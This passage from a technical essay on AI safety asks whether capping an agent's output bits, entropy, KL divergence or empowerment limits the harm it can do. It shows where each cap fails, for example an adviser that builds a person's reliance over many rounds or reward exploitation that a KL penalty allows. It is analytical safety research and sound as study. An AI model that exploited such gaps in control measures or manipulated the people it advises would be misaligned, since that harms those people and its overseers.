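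Even when the ranking is fixed in advance, a high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a case where any optimizer in the area would be sure to achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 times. The observer needs to know how likely the result is both with and without an optimizer.

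In his draft, Altair also suggests changing the starting conditions to see whether the system still reaches its supposed target. His example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern called a glider gun keeps producing small moving patterns called gliders. Altair proposed flipping each cell in turn, running the grid for 1,000 steps and counting the gliders, but he had not yet run the test. A set of coin tosses would fail this kind of check, because tossing the coins again would give a different result.

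None of these tests settles in general what counts as an optimizer. According to the research page *Defining optimization*, there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. The argument about output limits does not depend on one, because none of its premises involves a ranking.

### How much better one outcome is

A ranking also leaves out how far apart the outcomes are in value. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares two cases in which the second best of three outcomes occurs. In the first case, that outcome is nearly as good as the best, and in the second, it is barely better than the worst. If all three outcomes are equally likely by default, Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.58 bits in both cases.

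To account for the difference, the post uses utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. Like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a good measure should not depend on which zero and unit are chosen. The post proposes measuring each outcome's utility from that of the worst outcome. The amount of optimization is then the negative logarithm of the share of expected utility under the default that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

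This makes the result independent of the scale, but it doesn't solve the problem that prompted it. Suppose the three utilities are 0, 9 and 10 in one case and 0, 1 and 10 in the other. The worst outcome adds nothing to the total, so the top two account for all of it, and the second best scores 0 bits in both cases. The best outcome scores 0.93 bits when the second best is nearly as good and only 0.14 bits when the second best is almost worthless, but it should score more in the second case.

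The post itself rejects the repair because the score depends on the worst outcome, even an impossible one. Adding a sufficiently terrible impossible outcome returns the score to Yudkowsky's, although the post claims that it can make the score as low as one likes. For example, if an impossible outcome has utility −1,000,000, all three real outcomes are about a million units above the worst, so the differences between them hardly matter and the second best scores 0.58 bits again.

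The post also discusses John Wentworth's proposal for turning utilities into probabilities. An outcome of utility $u$ gets a probability proportional to $2^u$, so one more unit of utility doubles the probability. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code designed for those probabilities. This connects utility with bits, but each additional unit of utility counts as exactly one bit. Multiplying all the utilities by ten therefore turns an improvement of 2 bits into one of 20 without changing the agent's preferences.

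## What a limit on output proves

The argument's third premise is that an agent with at most $2^k$ outputs selects among at most $2^k$ distributions of outcomes, and can raise the probability of any event by at most a factor of $2^k$ over random output. The claim about selection is true only of a blind policy, which chooses its output without observing the world (and even then only if mixtures don't count as new distributions). An informed adviser can choose its message based on the morning's newspaper. With 1,024 possible newspapers and 1,024 messages, there are $1{,}024^{1{,}024}$ rules for choosing a message, and it takes 10,240 bits to name one of them. The claim about selection must therefore be restated as a bound on information, which is that outcomes carry at most $k$ bits about which policy the agent followed, however many it could have followed. The claim about probabilities holds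 as stated for informed policies too.

### What outcomes reveal about the policy

Let $\Pi$ be the agent's policy, $S$ the state of the world before it acts, $M$ its output and $W$ the outcome. The agent may observe any part of $S$, including parts hidden from everybody else. Assume that $\Pi$ is independent of $S$, and that the outcome depends on the policy only through $M$ and $S$. Then

$$I(\Pi;W) \le I(\Pi;M,S) = I(\Pi;S) + I(\Pi;M|S) \le 0 + H(M|S) \le k$$

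The first step is the data processing inequality. The equality splits the information about the policy into the part the state provides, which is zero by assumption, and the part the output adds once the state is known. The second part cannot exceed the output's entropy, which is at most $k$ bits.

A historian with a complete record of events, including the newspaper, therefore learns on average at most 10 of the 10,240 bits needed to identify the adviser's rule. The record shows what the adviser did with one newspaper, but not what it would have done with the other 1,023.

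The independence assumption matters because, without it, the outcome can carry a lot of information about the policy that did not come from the adviser's output. Suppose somebody sees the newspaper early and installs a different policy for each possible headline. Anyone who later reads the headline can then work out the policy, even if the adviser's message never arrived.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, apply the same counting to messages in the other direction, from a designer to an AI system that must learn what the designer wants. If the designer's message is $k$ bits long, the objective that the system constructs from it carries at most $k$ bits of information about the designer's real preferences. When the length can vary, the bound loosens slightly because the length also carries information. Conveying 1,000 bits of information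 then requires an average message length of at least 989 bits. Variable length has the same effect on output caps. A rule of "at most ten binary digits" permits 2,047 different strings, including the shorter ones and the empty one, so a designer who wants a 10-bit cap has to limit the number of possible strings instead of the number of digits.

### The ratio bound

Suppose the agent's policy is blind, and let $P(E|m)$ be the probability of event $E$ when the agent sends message $m$. Under random output, the probability of $E$ is the average of $P(E|m)$ over all $2^k$ messages. Since these probabilities are non-negative, their average is at least $1/2^k$ times the largest of them. The best message therefore makes $E$ at most $2^k$ times as likely as random output does. A policy that mixes several messages does no better than the best one, so the same bound applies to every blind policy.

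An informed policy chooses message $m$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(m|s)$. Then

$$P_\pi(E) = \sum_s P(s)\sum_m \pi(m|s)\,P(E|m,s) \le \sum_s P(s)\sum_m P(E|m,s) = 2^k\,P_{\text{random}}(E)$$

The only inequality comes from replacing $\pi(m|s)$ with 1, which is valid because no probability exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence, goals and observations all enter through $\pi(m|s)$, so the bound doesn't depend on them. The last equality holds because random output gives each message probability $1/2^k$ in every state.

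The same step works for an agent that sends many outputs and watches the results in between. The probability of any history is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and of the world's responses, and replacing the probability of each choice with 1 gives the bound again. Here $2^k$ must count sequences of outputs over the entire period, as the second premise requires.

Observation can let an agent reach the limit. Suppose a safe has one of 1,024 equally likely combinations and the adviser's message is the combination to try. A random message opens the safe with probability 1/1,024, and so does any policy that chooses the message without observing the combination. An adviser that has seen the combination opens the safe every time, which is 1,024 times as often as a random message does and exactly the limit.

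The ratio bound confirms the earlier figure for the adviser, whose 10 bits can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to at most about one in a million. The bound also applies when the disaster is something failing to happen, such as a dam not holding, because that is also an event.

### When one message is enough

Suppose message 512 reads "open the floodgates" and the person who receives it obeys, flooding the valley. A message drawn at random from the 1,024 possible messages then causes a flood with probability at least 1/1,024. Multiplying that probability by 1,024 gives a bound of at least 1, which rules nothing out. The bound can exclude a disaster only if no permitted message makes that disaster likely.

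The fourth premise requires more than that random output be harmless. Marklund and colleagues give some reasons to think it is harmless in some settings. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, and a coding agent that acts at random on the software for a power grid would rarely get a change accepted. They conclude that in such settings catastrophe comes from competence. But a change of 1,000 characters, at 6 bits a character, carries 6,000 bits. If even one such text would black out the grid, random typing produces a text that does so with a probability of at least $2^{-6000}$. That probability is too small to worry about, but the bound is still 1, which rules nothing out.

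For short messages, someone could try to measure the lottery's risk directly, but they would need about three billion random messages without a disaster to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the probability of disaster is below one in a billion. Reading all 1,024 messages and judging what each would do takes less work, but then the safety case depends on those judgements as well as on the theorem.

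### Weaker limits

A cap on the number of outputs is severe, so a designer may prefer to cap their entropy, which is an average. An entropy cap still gives the counting result, because the proof used only $H(M) \le k$, but it does not give the ratio bound. Consider an agent that sends a fixed message 99% of the time and otherwise sends one of $2^{1000}$ other messages, each equally likely. Its entropy is about 10.1 bits, made up of 0.08 bits for whether it departs from the fixed message and 10 bits (1% of 1,000) for which other message it sends. Suppose the other messages are passwords, the true password is equally likely to be any of them, and the agent has seen it. The agent can then break in 1% of the time, whereas a random guess succeeds about once in $2^{1000}$ attempts. An entropy cap also fails to exclude a blind agent that always sends the same fatal message, because that agent's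 output has zero entropy.

A cap on KL divergence fails more quietly. Suppose an event has default probability $p$ and the agent raises it to $q$. Merging all other outcomes into "not $E$" cannot increase the divergence, so

$$D(P_\pi\,\|\,P_0) \ge q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

With a KL cap of 10 bits and $p = 2^{-100}$, $q$ can reach just over 10%. The agent can attain that value by leaving the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. The log-ratio for the event is nearly 100 bits, but KL divergence averages log-ratios under the new distribution, so an event that the agent causes one time in ten adds only about a tenth of that. For a disaster with a baseline probability of one in a billion, the same cap allows a probability of about 37%. Keeping that probability below one in a million would require a cap of about 0.0000085 bits.

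Developers of language models use a KL penalty for a related purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model on a reward learned from human judgements, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this penalty protects against errors in the learned reward. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, loosening the penalty lets the best policy achieve arbitrarily high real utility. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

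This can happen because raising an event's probability from $2^{-100}$ to one in a thousand takes about 0.09 bits. If the reward model overrates that event by a million points, the average reward rises by 1,000 points, while the agent behaves as before 999 times in 1,000. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so their theorem is a warning about future rewards. They think heavy-tailed errors are plausible in those rewards because heavy tails are common in real-world data.

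A KL limit also depends on having a suitable base policy. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), such a limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. This holds only when the limit is small compared with $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of such an outcome under the base policy. The paper mainly addresses a base policy that only imitates a trusted one. Bayesian imitation can ensure that the trusted policy has a small KL divergence from the imitation. But even if the new policy also has a small divergence from the imitation, its divergence from the trusted policy may still be large.

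Suppose the trusted adviser always sends message 7. An imitator starts with one count for each of the 1,024 messages and adds a count whenever it sees a message. After 100,000 observations, the trusted adviser is 0.015 bits from the imitator. The imitator still gives message 900 a probability of 1 in 101,024, so an agent that always sends message 900 is 16.6 bits from the imitator and infinitely many bits from the trusted adviser. After 1,000 observations, that agent would have been 11 bits from the imitator, so a hundred times as much data added less than 6 bits. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves a comparable result for its own model. Keeping an agent from near-maximal reward takes a fairly tight KL limit, which designers can relax only extremely slowly as training data grows.

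KL penalties can still help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits a designer conveys about the real objective, some proxy objective and penalty strength give a better average result than any policy chosen without information about that objective. The theorem assumes that the best of these uninformed policies sometimes differ in real value. It concerns expected value, so it does not bound the probability of a rare disaster.

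A cap on empowerment fails too. Suppose each of the adviser's 1,024 messages would bring about a different outcome, but each gets through only one time in ten, and otherwise nothing happens. The capacity is a tenth of 10 bits, or 1 bit. A random message produces a particular outcome with probability 1 in 10,240, while an adviser that wants that outcome produces it one time in ten. The adviser therefore makes the outcome 1,024 times as likely, and a bound of $2^1$ would be too low by a factor of 512. Jung and colleagues' agent with 100 actions also broke such a bound, but it did so because 99 of the actions were duplicates, and an even mixture of the two states would have been a better default. Here there are no duplicates and choosing messages at random already attains the capacity, so a different distribution over messages would not help.

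### The worst-case count

There is a quantity between capacity and the number of outputs that does not average in this way. For each outcome $y$, take the highest probability that any action gives it. Add these up over all outcomes and take the logarithm:

$$L = \log_2 \sum_y \max_a p(y|a)$$

If actions make no difference, the probabilities sum to 1 and $L$ is zero. If each of 1,024 messages leads to its own outcome with certainty, the sum is 1,024 and $L$ is 10 bits. Suppose someone picks a target at random from $n$ possible outcomes and tells the agent, which then takes the best action for that target. The agent's average probability of success is $2^L/n$.

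| System | Capacity (bits) | Worst-case count (bits) | Log of number of actions (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch with a 1% fault rate | 0.919 | 0.986 | 1 |
| Stiff door | 0.322 | 0.585 | 1 |
| 100 actions, two outcomes | 1 | 1 | 6.64 |
| 1,024 messages, each getting through one time in ten | 1 | 6.69 | 10 |

The worst-case count cannot exceed the last column, because the largest of several probabilities is at most their sum, and the probabilities for each action sum to 1 over the outcomes. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that it is also never below the capacity. Write $Z$ for the sum, so that $L = \log_2 Z$, and define a default distribution

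$$q(y) = \frac{\max_a p(y|a)}{Z}$$

No action makes any outcome more than $Z$ times as likely as $q$ does, so the KL divergence of each action's outcome distribution from $q$ is at most $\log_2 Z$. Mutual information is the average divergence of these distributions from their own mixture, and measuring from $q$ instead cannot lower that average. The mutual information is therefore at most $\log_2 Z$ for every distribution over actions, and so is the capacity, which is the maximum over those distributions.

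Heitzig and Potham arrived at the sum by asking a different question, how to measure the power of a person whom an AI system is meant to help. They raise the person's probability of attaining each possible goal to a power that favours reliable success, add up the results, and take the logarithm. Their measure is the worst-case count when the exponent is 1, there is one goal for each final outcome, and the person always picks the best action. The choice of goals addresses the earlier complaint about the board of seven switches. If every arrangement of the switches satisfies the same single goal, the measure gives the person 0 bits, while empowerment over the final arrangement gives 6 bits because the person can reach 64 of the 128 arrangements with at most three flips. Heitzig and Potham prove the inequality for a single choice and conjecture similar ones for sequences of choices.

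No policy that chooses among these actions makes any event more than $2^L$ times as likely as it is under the default $q$, and no other default allows a smaller factor. But in the example where messages get through one time in ten, $q$ gives "nothing happens" a probability below 1%, although every message leaves things unchanged 90% of the time. No behaviour of the adviser would produce this distribution, so nobody could observe how often it leads to disaster. A comparison with random output still requires the factor $2^k$.

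The limit of $k$ bits still holds when the agent can observe its environment. By the ratio bound, no informed policy makes any outcome more than $2^k$ times as likely as random output does. The probabilities under random output sum to 1 across outcomes, so the highest probabilities that informed policies can give each outcome sum to at most $2^k$.

Computer security researchers already knew the same formula as a measure of leaked secrets. In 2009, Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring a leak by how much it multiplies an observer's chance of guessing the secret. To argue against using mutual information instead, he compared two leaks of a secret number, here taken to be 64 bits long. The first leak reveals the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and almost nothing otherwise. The second always reveals the first nine bits. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first leak and 9 bits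 for the second, which makes the second look worse. Yet an observer can guess the entire secret at least one time in eight after the first leak, and only once in $2^{55}$ times after the second. The worst-case count is about 61 bits for the first leak and 9 bits for the second.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, recount this history and extend the measure. Braun and colleagues had used the worst-case value of Smith's ratio over all probability distributions for the secret. Issa and colleagues instead let the observer try to guess anything that depends on the secret, including things that also depend partly on chance. They call the worst case over all such targets maximal leakage, and prove that it equals the formula for $L$ whenever every value of the secret has nonzero probability. The result stays the same if the observer may guess several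 times, or may choose what to guess after seeing the leak.

A small capacity does not guarantee a small worst-case count. Issa and colleagues prove that the worst-case count can exceed any fixed multiple of mutual information. A switch that fails 49% of the time has a capacity of 0.00029 bits and a worst-case count of 0.029 bits, about a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the failure rate approaches 50%.

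Maximal leakage obeys a data processing inequality and is at most the logarithm of the number of values the observation can take. For a blind adviser, this strengthens the earlier result about the historian. If the adviser has one of a million equally likely aims, someone who sees every consequence of its message has at most a 1,024 in a million chance of guessing the aim correctly. The bound on mutual information did not give such a limit for a single guess.

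Consequences often reach several people, and Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, study how the count grows when they do. Suppose each of the adviser's messages reaches each of two readers independently one time in 100. For either reader, the sum of highest probabilities is 11.2. Multiplying the two sums gives an upper bound of 126 for both readers together, or about 7 bits, while the exact value is 21.4, or 4.4 bits. Makur and Singh prove a tighter bound for some networks by subtracting a term for how often different inputs lead to the same intermediate state. If messages reach the readers more reliably, the product soon exceeds 1,024, the number of possible messages, which then becomes the better bound.

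### Quantilizers

An agent can also keep to a ratio cap by how it chooses actions. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) start from a base distribution, such as the actions that competent people usually take. A $q$-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, as restated in *when to use quantilization*. A 0.1-quantilizer that considers 1,000 equally common human decisions picks one of the best 100, each with probability 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

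A $q$-quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The expected value of any non-negative cost, including one the ranking ignores, is therefore at most $1/q$ times its expected value under the base distribution. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the bound as 10 times the base distribution's expected cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

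Quantilizers also have the highest expected utility of any policy under this constraint, because they give the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. A policy with a ratio cap of 1,024 is also within 10 bits of KL divergence, because KL divergence is an average of log-ratios and cannot exceed the largest one. But a policy within 10 bits can still exceed the ratio cap, as in the earlier example of the event with default probability $2^{-100}$.

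A 10-bit output cap can do almost the same job. Suppose a designer draws 1,024 plans at random from the base distribution, prints them as the list of permitted messages, and lets the adviser pick one. The best plan on the list falls in the top 1/1,024 of the base distribution about 63% of the time, so the adviser does roughly as well as a $1/1{,}024$-quantilizer. The printed list works even if the adviser is untrusted, whereas a quantilizer's guarantee holds only if the agent follows the rule. MIRI acknowledges that even then the guarantee is weak in repeated games.

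The choice of $q$ trades performance against safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Taylor's work and considers limiting how strongly an AI system optimizes. The hope is that exploiting a flaw in a reward takes more optimization than doing what the designers intended. But the paper expects such limits to reduce planning ability too much to be worthwhile. It gives no measurements to support this forecast, but the forecast is consistent with the mathematics. A ratio cap applies equally to brilliant and terrible plans, so designers can favour the brilliant ones only by choosing a better base distribution.

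### Bits lost over a distance

John Wentworth proved a theorem about what happens to bits of optimization after they leave the agent. Let $A$ be its output and $B$ some later state of the world that depends on the agent only through $A$. The chain rule splits the KL divergence of the pair from its default in two ways:

$$D(A,B) = D(A) + D(B|A) = D(B) + D(A|B)$$

Here $D(A)$ is short for $D(P_\pi(A)\,\|\,P_0(A))$, and $D(B|A)$ is the average divergence in $B$ given $A$. The world responds to a given output the same way whether the agent or the default produced it, so $D(B|A)$ is zero. Since $D(A|B)$ cannot be negative, $D(B) \le D(A)$. Repeating this step along a chain shows that the number of bits never increases with distance.

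Wentworth illustrated this with a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second, or 36 million bits in an hour of play. If a perfect player can make some absurd event certain, such as every character falling over dead at once, that event must have a probability of at least $2^{-36{,}000{,}000}$ under random inputs. One reader objected that the natural default for a game is no input, which would allow the divergence to be arbitrarily large. The 36-million-bit figure depends on random input being the default, but the inequality holds for any default.

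Another commenter thought Wentworth had left out the assumption that everything in a later layer of the world must come after everything in the earlier layer. Suppose a reader decides what to do with the adviser's message and then files an illegible note about the decision. If somebody labels the note as layer one and the decision as layer two, the number of bits seems to rise from zero in the first layer to as many as 10 in the second. Wentworth replied that the direction of the arrows should not matter, because each layer was supposed to mediate between those before and after it. His condition excludes this case, since the note does not mediate between the message and the decision. But the condition has to be explicit, because without it the theorem can fail when the layers are labelled this way.

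With random output as the default, an output cap limits $D(A)$ to $k$ bits, and by the theorem, the same limit applies to every later state. This limit is far weaker than the ratio bound for a rare disaster, since 10 bits of divergence would allow the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to reach 37%. A chain can still improve the ratio bound for a blind adviser. Suppose half of the 1,024 messages lead the reader to act, the other half lead the reader to do nothing, and later events depend only on that decision. The adviser can then at most double the probability of either decision, and therefore of any later event.

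Both results about chains fail if the agent has observed something that also affects the later steps. The discussion of observation gives a one-bit example. The ratio bound of $2^k$ still holds, because its proof depends only on the number of available outputs, not on how often the agent uses each one.

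## Why few bits can carry high stakes

The argument's fourth premise is that disaster is so rare under random output that it stays rare even if its probability rises by a factor of $2^k$. Whether this is true depends on what the outputs are connected to, which a count of outputs doesn't capture. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) ran into this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when they considered penalizing a machine for its empowerment. They wanted to keep a robot out of positions where it could easily do damage, even unintentionally. A cleaning robot, for example, should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Empowerment seemed a natural measure of this potential for damage, because an agent locked in a small room has little empowerment and an agent with the key has more. But they gave three reasons why the penalty would not quite work.

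A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses gives an agent two actions, pressing it or leaving it alone. The agent's empowerment is therefore at most 1 bit, the same as for a button that works a hall lamp. Amodei and colleagues explain that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings more than how much it changes them. An agent with a separate switch for each house would have a million bits of empowerment, because it could black out any selection of houses. But if every dark house adds to the damage, the worst it could do is black out all of them, which the agent with one button can also do.

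Empowerment can also be high when little is at stake, because a record of the agent's actions is enough to raise it. If the adviser's reader acts on none of the 1,024 possible messages but copies each one received into a notebook, the adviser still has its full 10 bits of empowerment, because the notebook shows which message it sent. A penalty on empowerment would then give the adviser a reason to stop people from keeping records, which its supervisors would especially want to avoid.

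The penalty can even encourage damage. An agent standing next to a vase can break it or leave it, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment over the vase. Once the vase is broken, the agent has none. An agent that is trying to reduce its own empowerment can therefore gain by smashing the vase straight away. Only the penalty creates this motive. If a designer caps the output from outside instead, the agent gets nothing for having fewer options. The button, however, is as much of a problem for caps as for penalties.

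Amodei and colleagues still found empowerment instructive because it is a simple quantity that captures a very general notion of influence. They left finding a better variant to future research.

### The button and the ratio bound

An agent with the button has one bit of output, so by the ratio bound it can at most double the probability of a blackout compared with random pressing. Random pressing causes a blackout half the time, so the bound allows the agent to cause one with certainty, and the agent can do so.

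Adding harmless buttons does not help. It makes a random blackout rarer, but the factor grows just as fast, as it does with the message that opens the floodgates.

The KL count doesn't distinguish the blackout from a trivial event either, even with a more natural default. If a million houses lose power by accident on one day in 10,000, an agent that makes it happen today achieves 13.3 bits. An agent that gets the mayor to wear odd socks also achieves 13.3 bits if she normally does so on one day in 10,000, because the count depends only on how rare the event is by default.

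### Who supplied the other bits

Someone who defends counting bits can reply that the button seems powerful only because other people did nearly all the work. They laid the cables and ran the supply for a million houses through one breaker, and very few arrangements of that much metal would have this effect. By the time the agent arrives, the builders have narrowed the possible futures to two, and the agent picks one. If their choices came to a million bits, the agent has contributed one bit out of 1,000,001.

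This is a sensible way to divide the credit. Yudkowsky did something similar for Deep Blue when he granted that its programmers could take credit for all its victories because they had done the one task of writing the program. The reply also explains why a single bit usually has so little effect where nobody has built anything, though one footstep can start an avalanche.

The reply doesn't help with a safety guarantee, which concerns what the agent can cause in the world as it is now. The builders' million bits are there whether or not the agent presses the button, so they don't make pressing less likely. The builders' intentions don't matter either. They may have installed the breaker so that engineers could work on the lines safely, but whoever controls it now decides how to use it. Any limit that took account of the builders' bits would have to restrict what people connect to the agent's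 output, rather than the agent's choice among outputs.

### A limit on what each bit can cost

The argument therefore needs an extra assumption about stakes. A bound on sensitivity would be enough. Write each message $m$ as a string of $k$ binary digits, and let $\ell(m,s)$ be the loss when the agent sends $m$ in state $s$ of the world. Assume that changing any one digit changes the loss by at most $\lambda$, whatever the other digits are and whatever the state is. Then for any two messages

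$$|\ell(m,s)-\ell(m',s)| \le k\lambda$$

We can prove this by changing $m$ into $m'$ one digit at a time. That takes at most $k$ steps, and each step changes the loss by at most $\lambda$. For example, if a message has 10 bits and changing any one of them changes the loss by at most 100 dollars, no message can cost over 1,000 dollars more than any other.

With this bound, the designer can compare the agent with a message whose effects are familiar, such as "no advice today", whereas the ratio bound requires knowing what random output would do. If the familiar message never costs more than 500 dollars, no message ever costs more than 1,500. The inequality holds in each state of the world separately, so it still applies to an adviser that has observed the state.

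Ten separate accounts of 100 dollars satisfy the condition if each digit of the message decides whether to empty one of them, because the losses add up. But the accounts have to be separate in every respect. Suppose the owner's lender can force a bankruptcy, at a cost of a million dollars, on any day when all ten are empty. Emptying one account while the other nine are full still costs 100 dollars, so somebody who tested each digit on its own, starting from the normal setting, would conclude that $\lambda$ is 100 dollars. It is actually 1,000,100 dollars, the cost of emptying the last account when the other nine are already empty.

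Other connections fail the condition more obviously. Flipping a circuit breaker, signing the sale of a house and ordering a missile launch are each a single yes-or-no choice, and there is no general limit on how large the consequences of such a choice can be. If a computer already holds a program that erases a company's records, one short command will run it. People build such things because they want large effects without having to specify every detail, so a world with a lot of useful machinery has many places where a few bits can do great harm. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that leak secrets. Limiting the bits limits the harm if the harm is spread over many bits of the secret, but not if a few facts account for most of it.

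The sensitivity condition may not save much work. If the worst message costs $R$ more than the best, the inequality implies that $\lambda$ is at least $R/k$, so showing that $\lambda$ is small also rules out a large $R$. The adviser has only 1,024 possible messages but 5,120 pairs of messages that differ in one digit, so a designer who knows nothing else about the situation would do better to assess each message directly. The condition is useful when the construction guarantees it, as with the separate accounts.

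### Finding the limit in an open world

Sometimes a designer can limit what the receiver can do. The adviser's reader might have 1,000 dollars to spend and no other authority. The reader can then spend at most 1,000 dollars however many bits the adviser sends, so capping the adviser's output doesn't lower that maximum. Limiting the number of outputs becomes useful when each one authorizes additional spending, for example if every message can approve one refund of up to 100 dollars. Even so, a spending limit doesn't limit the harm that a purchase can cause, since a reader could start a destructive fire with a cheap box of matches.

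When nobody has a complete list of what the output is connected to, the stakes are hard to learn from experience because the informative experiments are the dangerous ones. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that makes a one-bit choice at each step between committing, which means running an existing policy, and abstaining. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing about what committing would have earned.

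The paper's analysis assumes that similar situations have similar rewards. If $x$ and $x'$ describe two situations, the rewards for committing in them differ by at most $L\,\|x-x'\|$ for some constant $L$. Suppose $L$ is 10 and committing has earned −1 in one situation. Committing in a situation 0.5 away must then earn at least −6. This is a reasonable way to extend what an agent has learned to nearby cases, but $L$ is itself a bound on sensitivity that someone has to know or assume in advance. Two identical switches, one controlling a hall lamp and the other the power grid, would break the assumption if the agent's description covered only how a switch looks.

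When the output goes to a person, $\lambda$ also depends on how readily that person does what the message recommends, and the adviser can influence this. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk. In each round the person follows the advice with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This probability then changes according to

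$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

where $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. Take a reader who follows 1% of the advice at first, with $\eta = 0.1$ for every message and no fading. After 15 messages the reader follows 80% of it. If obeying the worst message would cost 10,000 dollars, the expected cost of that message has risen from 100 dollars to about 8,000. An inspector who measured the reader's obedience on the first day would have been right about the first day only.

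Inspecting each message may not catch this, because in Oberman's model a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway. The model also covers an adviser rewarded for the person's approval in each round. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy never includes building reliance when sessions last 15 rounds, but does when they last 16. Capping $\varepsilon$ from outside limits how much the person loses of what they could otherwise have guaranteed themselves, and resetting memory often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance, but neither measure recovers value the adviser has already steered away.

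A small influence in each round can also add up to a large loss. Oberman bounds the difference in total value between two processes when each round's payoff is between 0 and 1 and counts $\gamma$ times as much as the previous round's. If the processes differ by at most $\kappa$ in the probability of any event in each round, their total values differ by at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible loss is 100. An influence of 1% per round gives a bound of $0.01/0.01^2 = 100$, so the bound doesn't rule out even that loss.

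### Measures that include goals

Since bits leave out what people care about, one might try a measure that includes goals, such as the power measure already compared with the worst-case count. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, hoped that AI systems could use an early version of it to help people without guessing what they want. A goal here is a set of states that a person might like to bring about. In symbols, the power of person $h$ in state $s$ is

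$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1 and $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they pursued it, allowing for their mistakes and for what everybody else does. Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits. With $\zeta = 2$, someone who can pursue any of four goals but succeeds only half the time has 0 bits.

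The measure improves on empowerment in some ways. A robot that maximized a person's empowerment would offer them as many options as possible, but people make more mistakes with long menus. If a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, a robot using this measure with $\zeta = 2$ would stop at about 19 options. Heitzig and Potham also trained a simulated robot to raise the power of a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, although it did not know where the person wanted to go. (The world was a small grid, so this is a proof of concept and not much more.)

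If the possible goals are "grid on" and "grid off", someone with the button can reach either for certain and has 1 bit of power. The owner of a hall lamp also has 1 bit. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham adopt this principle as an axiom of neutrality, under which a person's power depends on how many goals they can reach and how reliably, but not on which goals those are.

The answer does change if the list of goals is longer. Suppose it has two goals for every house, one for having its lights on at midnight and one for having them off. Whoever holds the button can reach any one of these two million goals for certain, so they have 20.9 bits of power. The hall lamp still gives 1 bit, so the button now correctly ranks above it. But a switch for a million fairy lights would also score 20.9 bits if each light had its own pair of goals. The ranking is correct only if someone has already decided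 to list goals for houses and not for fairy lights.

Another possibility is to look at the people in the houses instead of the person with the button. The 2026 paper combines the power $I_h$ of many individuals into one number:

$$P(s) = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets how much weight $P$ gives to the least powerful people. If $\xi = 1$ and a million people each have 10 bits of power with electricity and 5 bits without it, cutting off one person lowers $P$ by about 0.000045 bits, while cutting off everybody lowers it by 5 bits. A designer could therefore judge an agent's outputs by how much each would lower $P$, and by that measure the million-house button would be far more dangerous than a single-house one.

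This is a more promising use of the measure, but neutrality still applies. Losing the ability to reach a hospital counts for no more, in itself, than losing the ability to paint a fence green. The fall in $P$ also depends on who is in the sum. If only ten villagers are counted and all of them lose their electricity, $P$ falls by 5 bits again. The button is dangerous because it lets one person affect other people's power, and Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate how far one person can do that.

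Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this kind of power with empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. It is the mutual information between a person's goal $G$ and the whole course of events $S_{0:T}$, or how much an observer could learn from what happened about what the person wanted. They prove that

$$B \le I(G;S_{0:T}) \le I(A_{1:T}\to S_{1:T}) \le \mathfrak{E}_{\text{closed}}$$

The goal affects events only through the person's actions, so an observer cannot learn more about the goal from events than the directed information from actions to events. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this directed information. The lower limit $B$ rises with the person's power to attain goals. An observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came about will be right at least as often as the person succeeds, and Fano's inequality converts this rate into a minimum number of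 bits.

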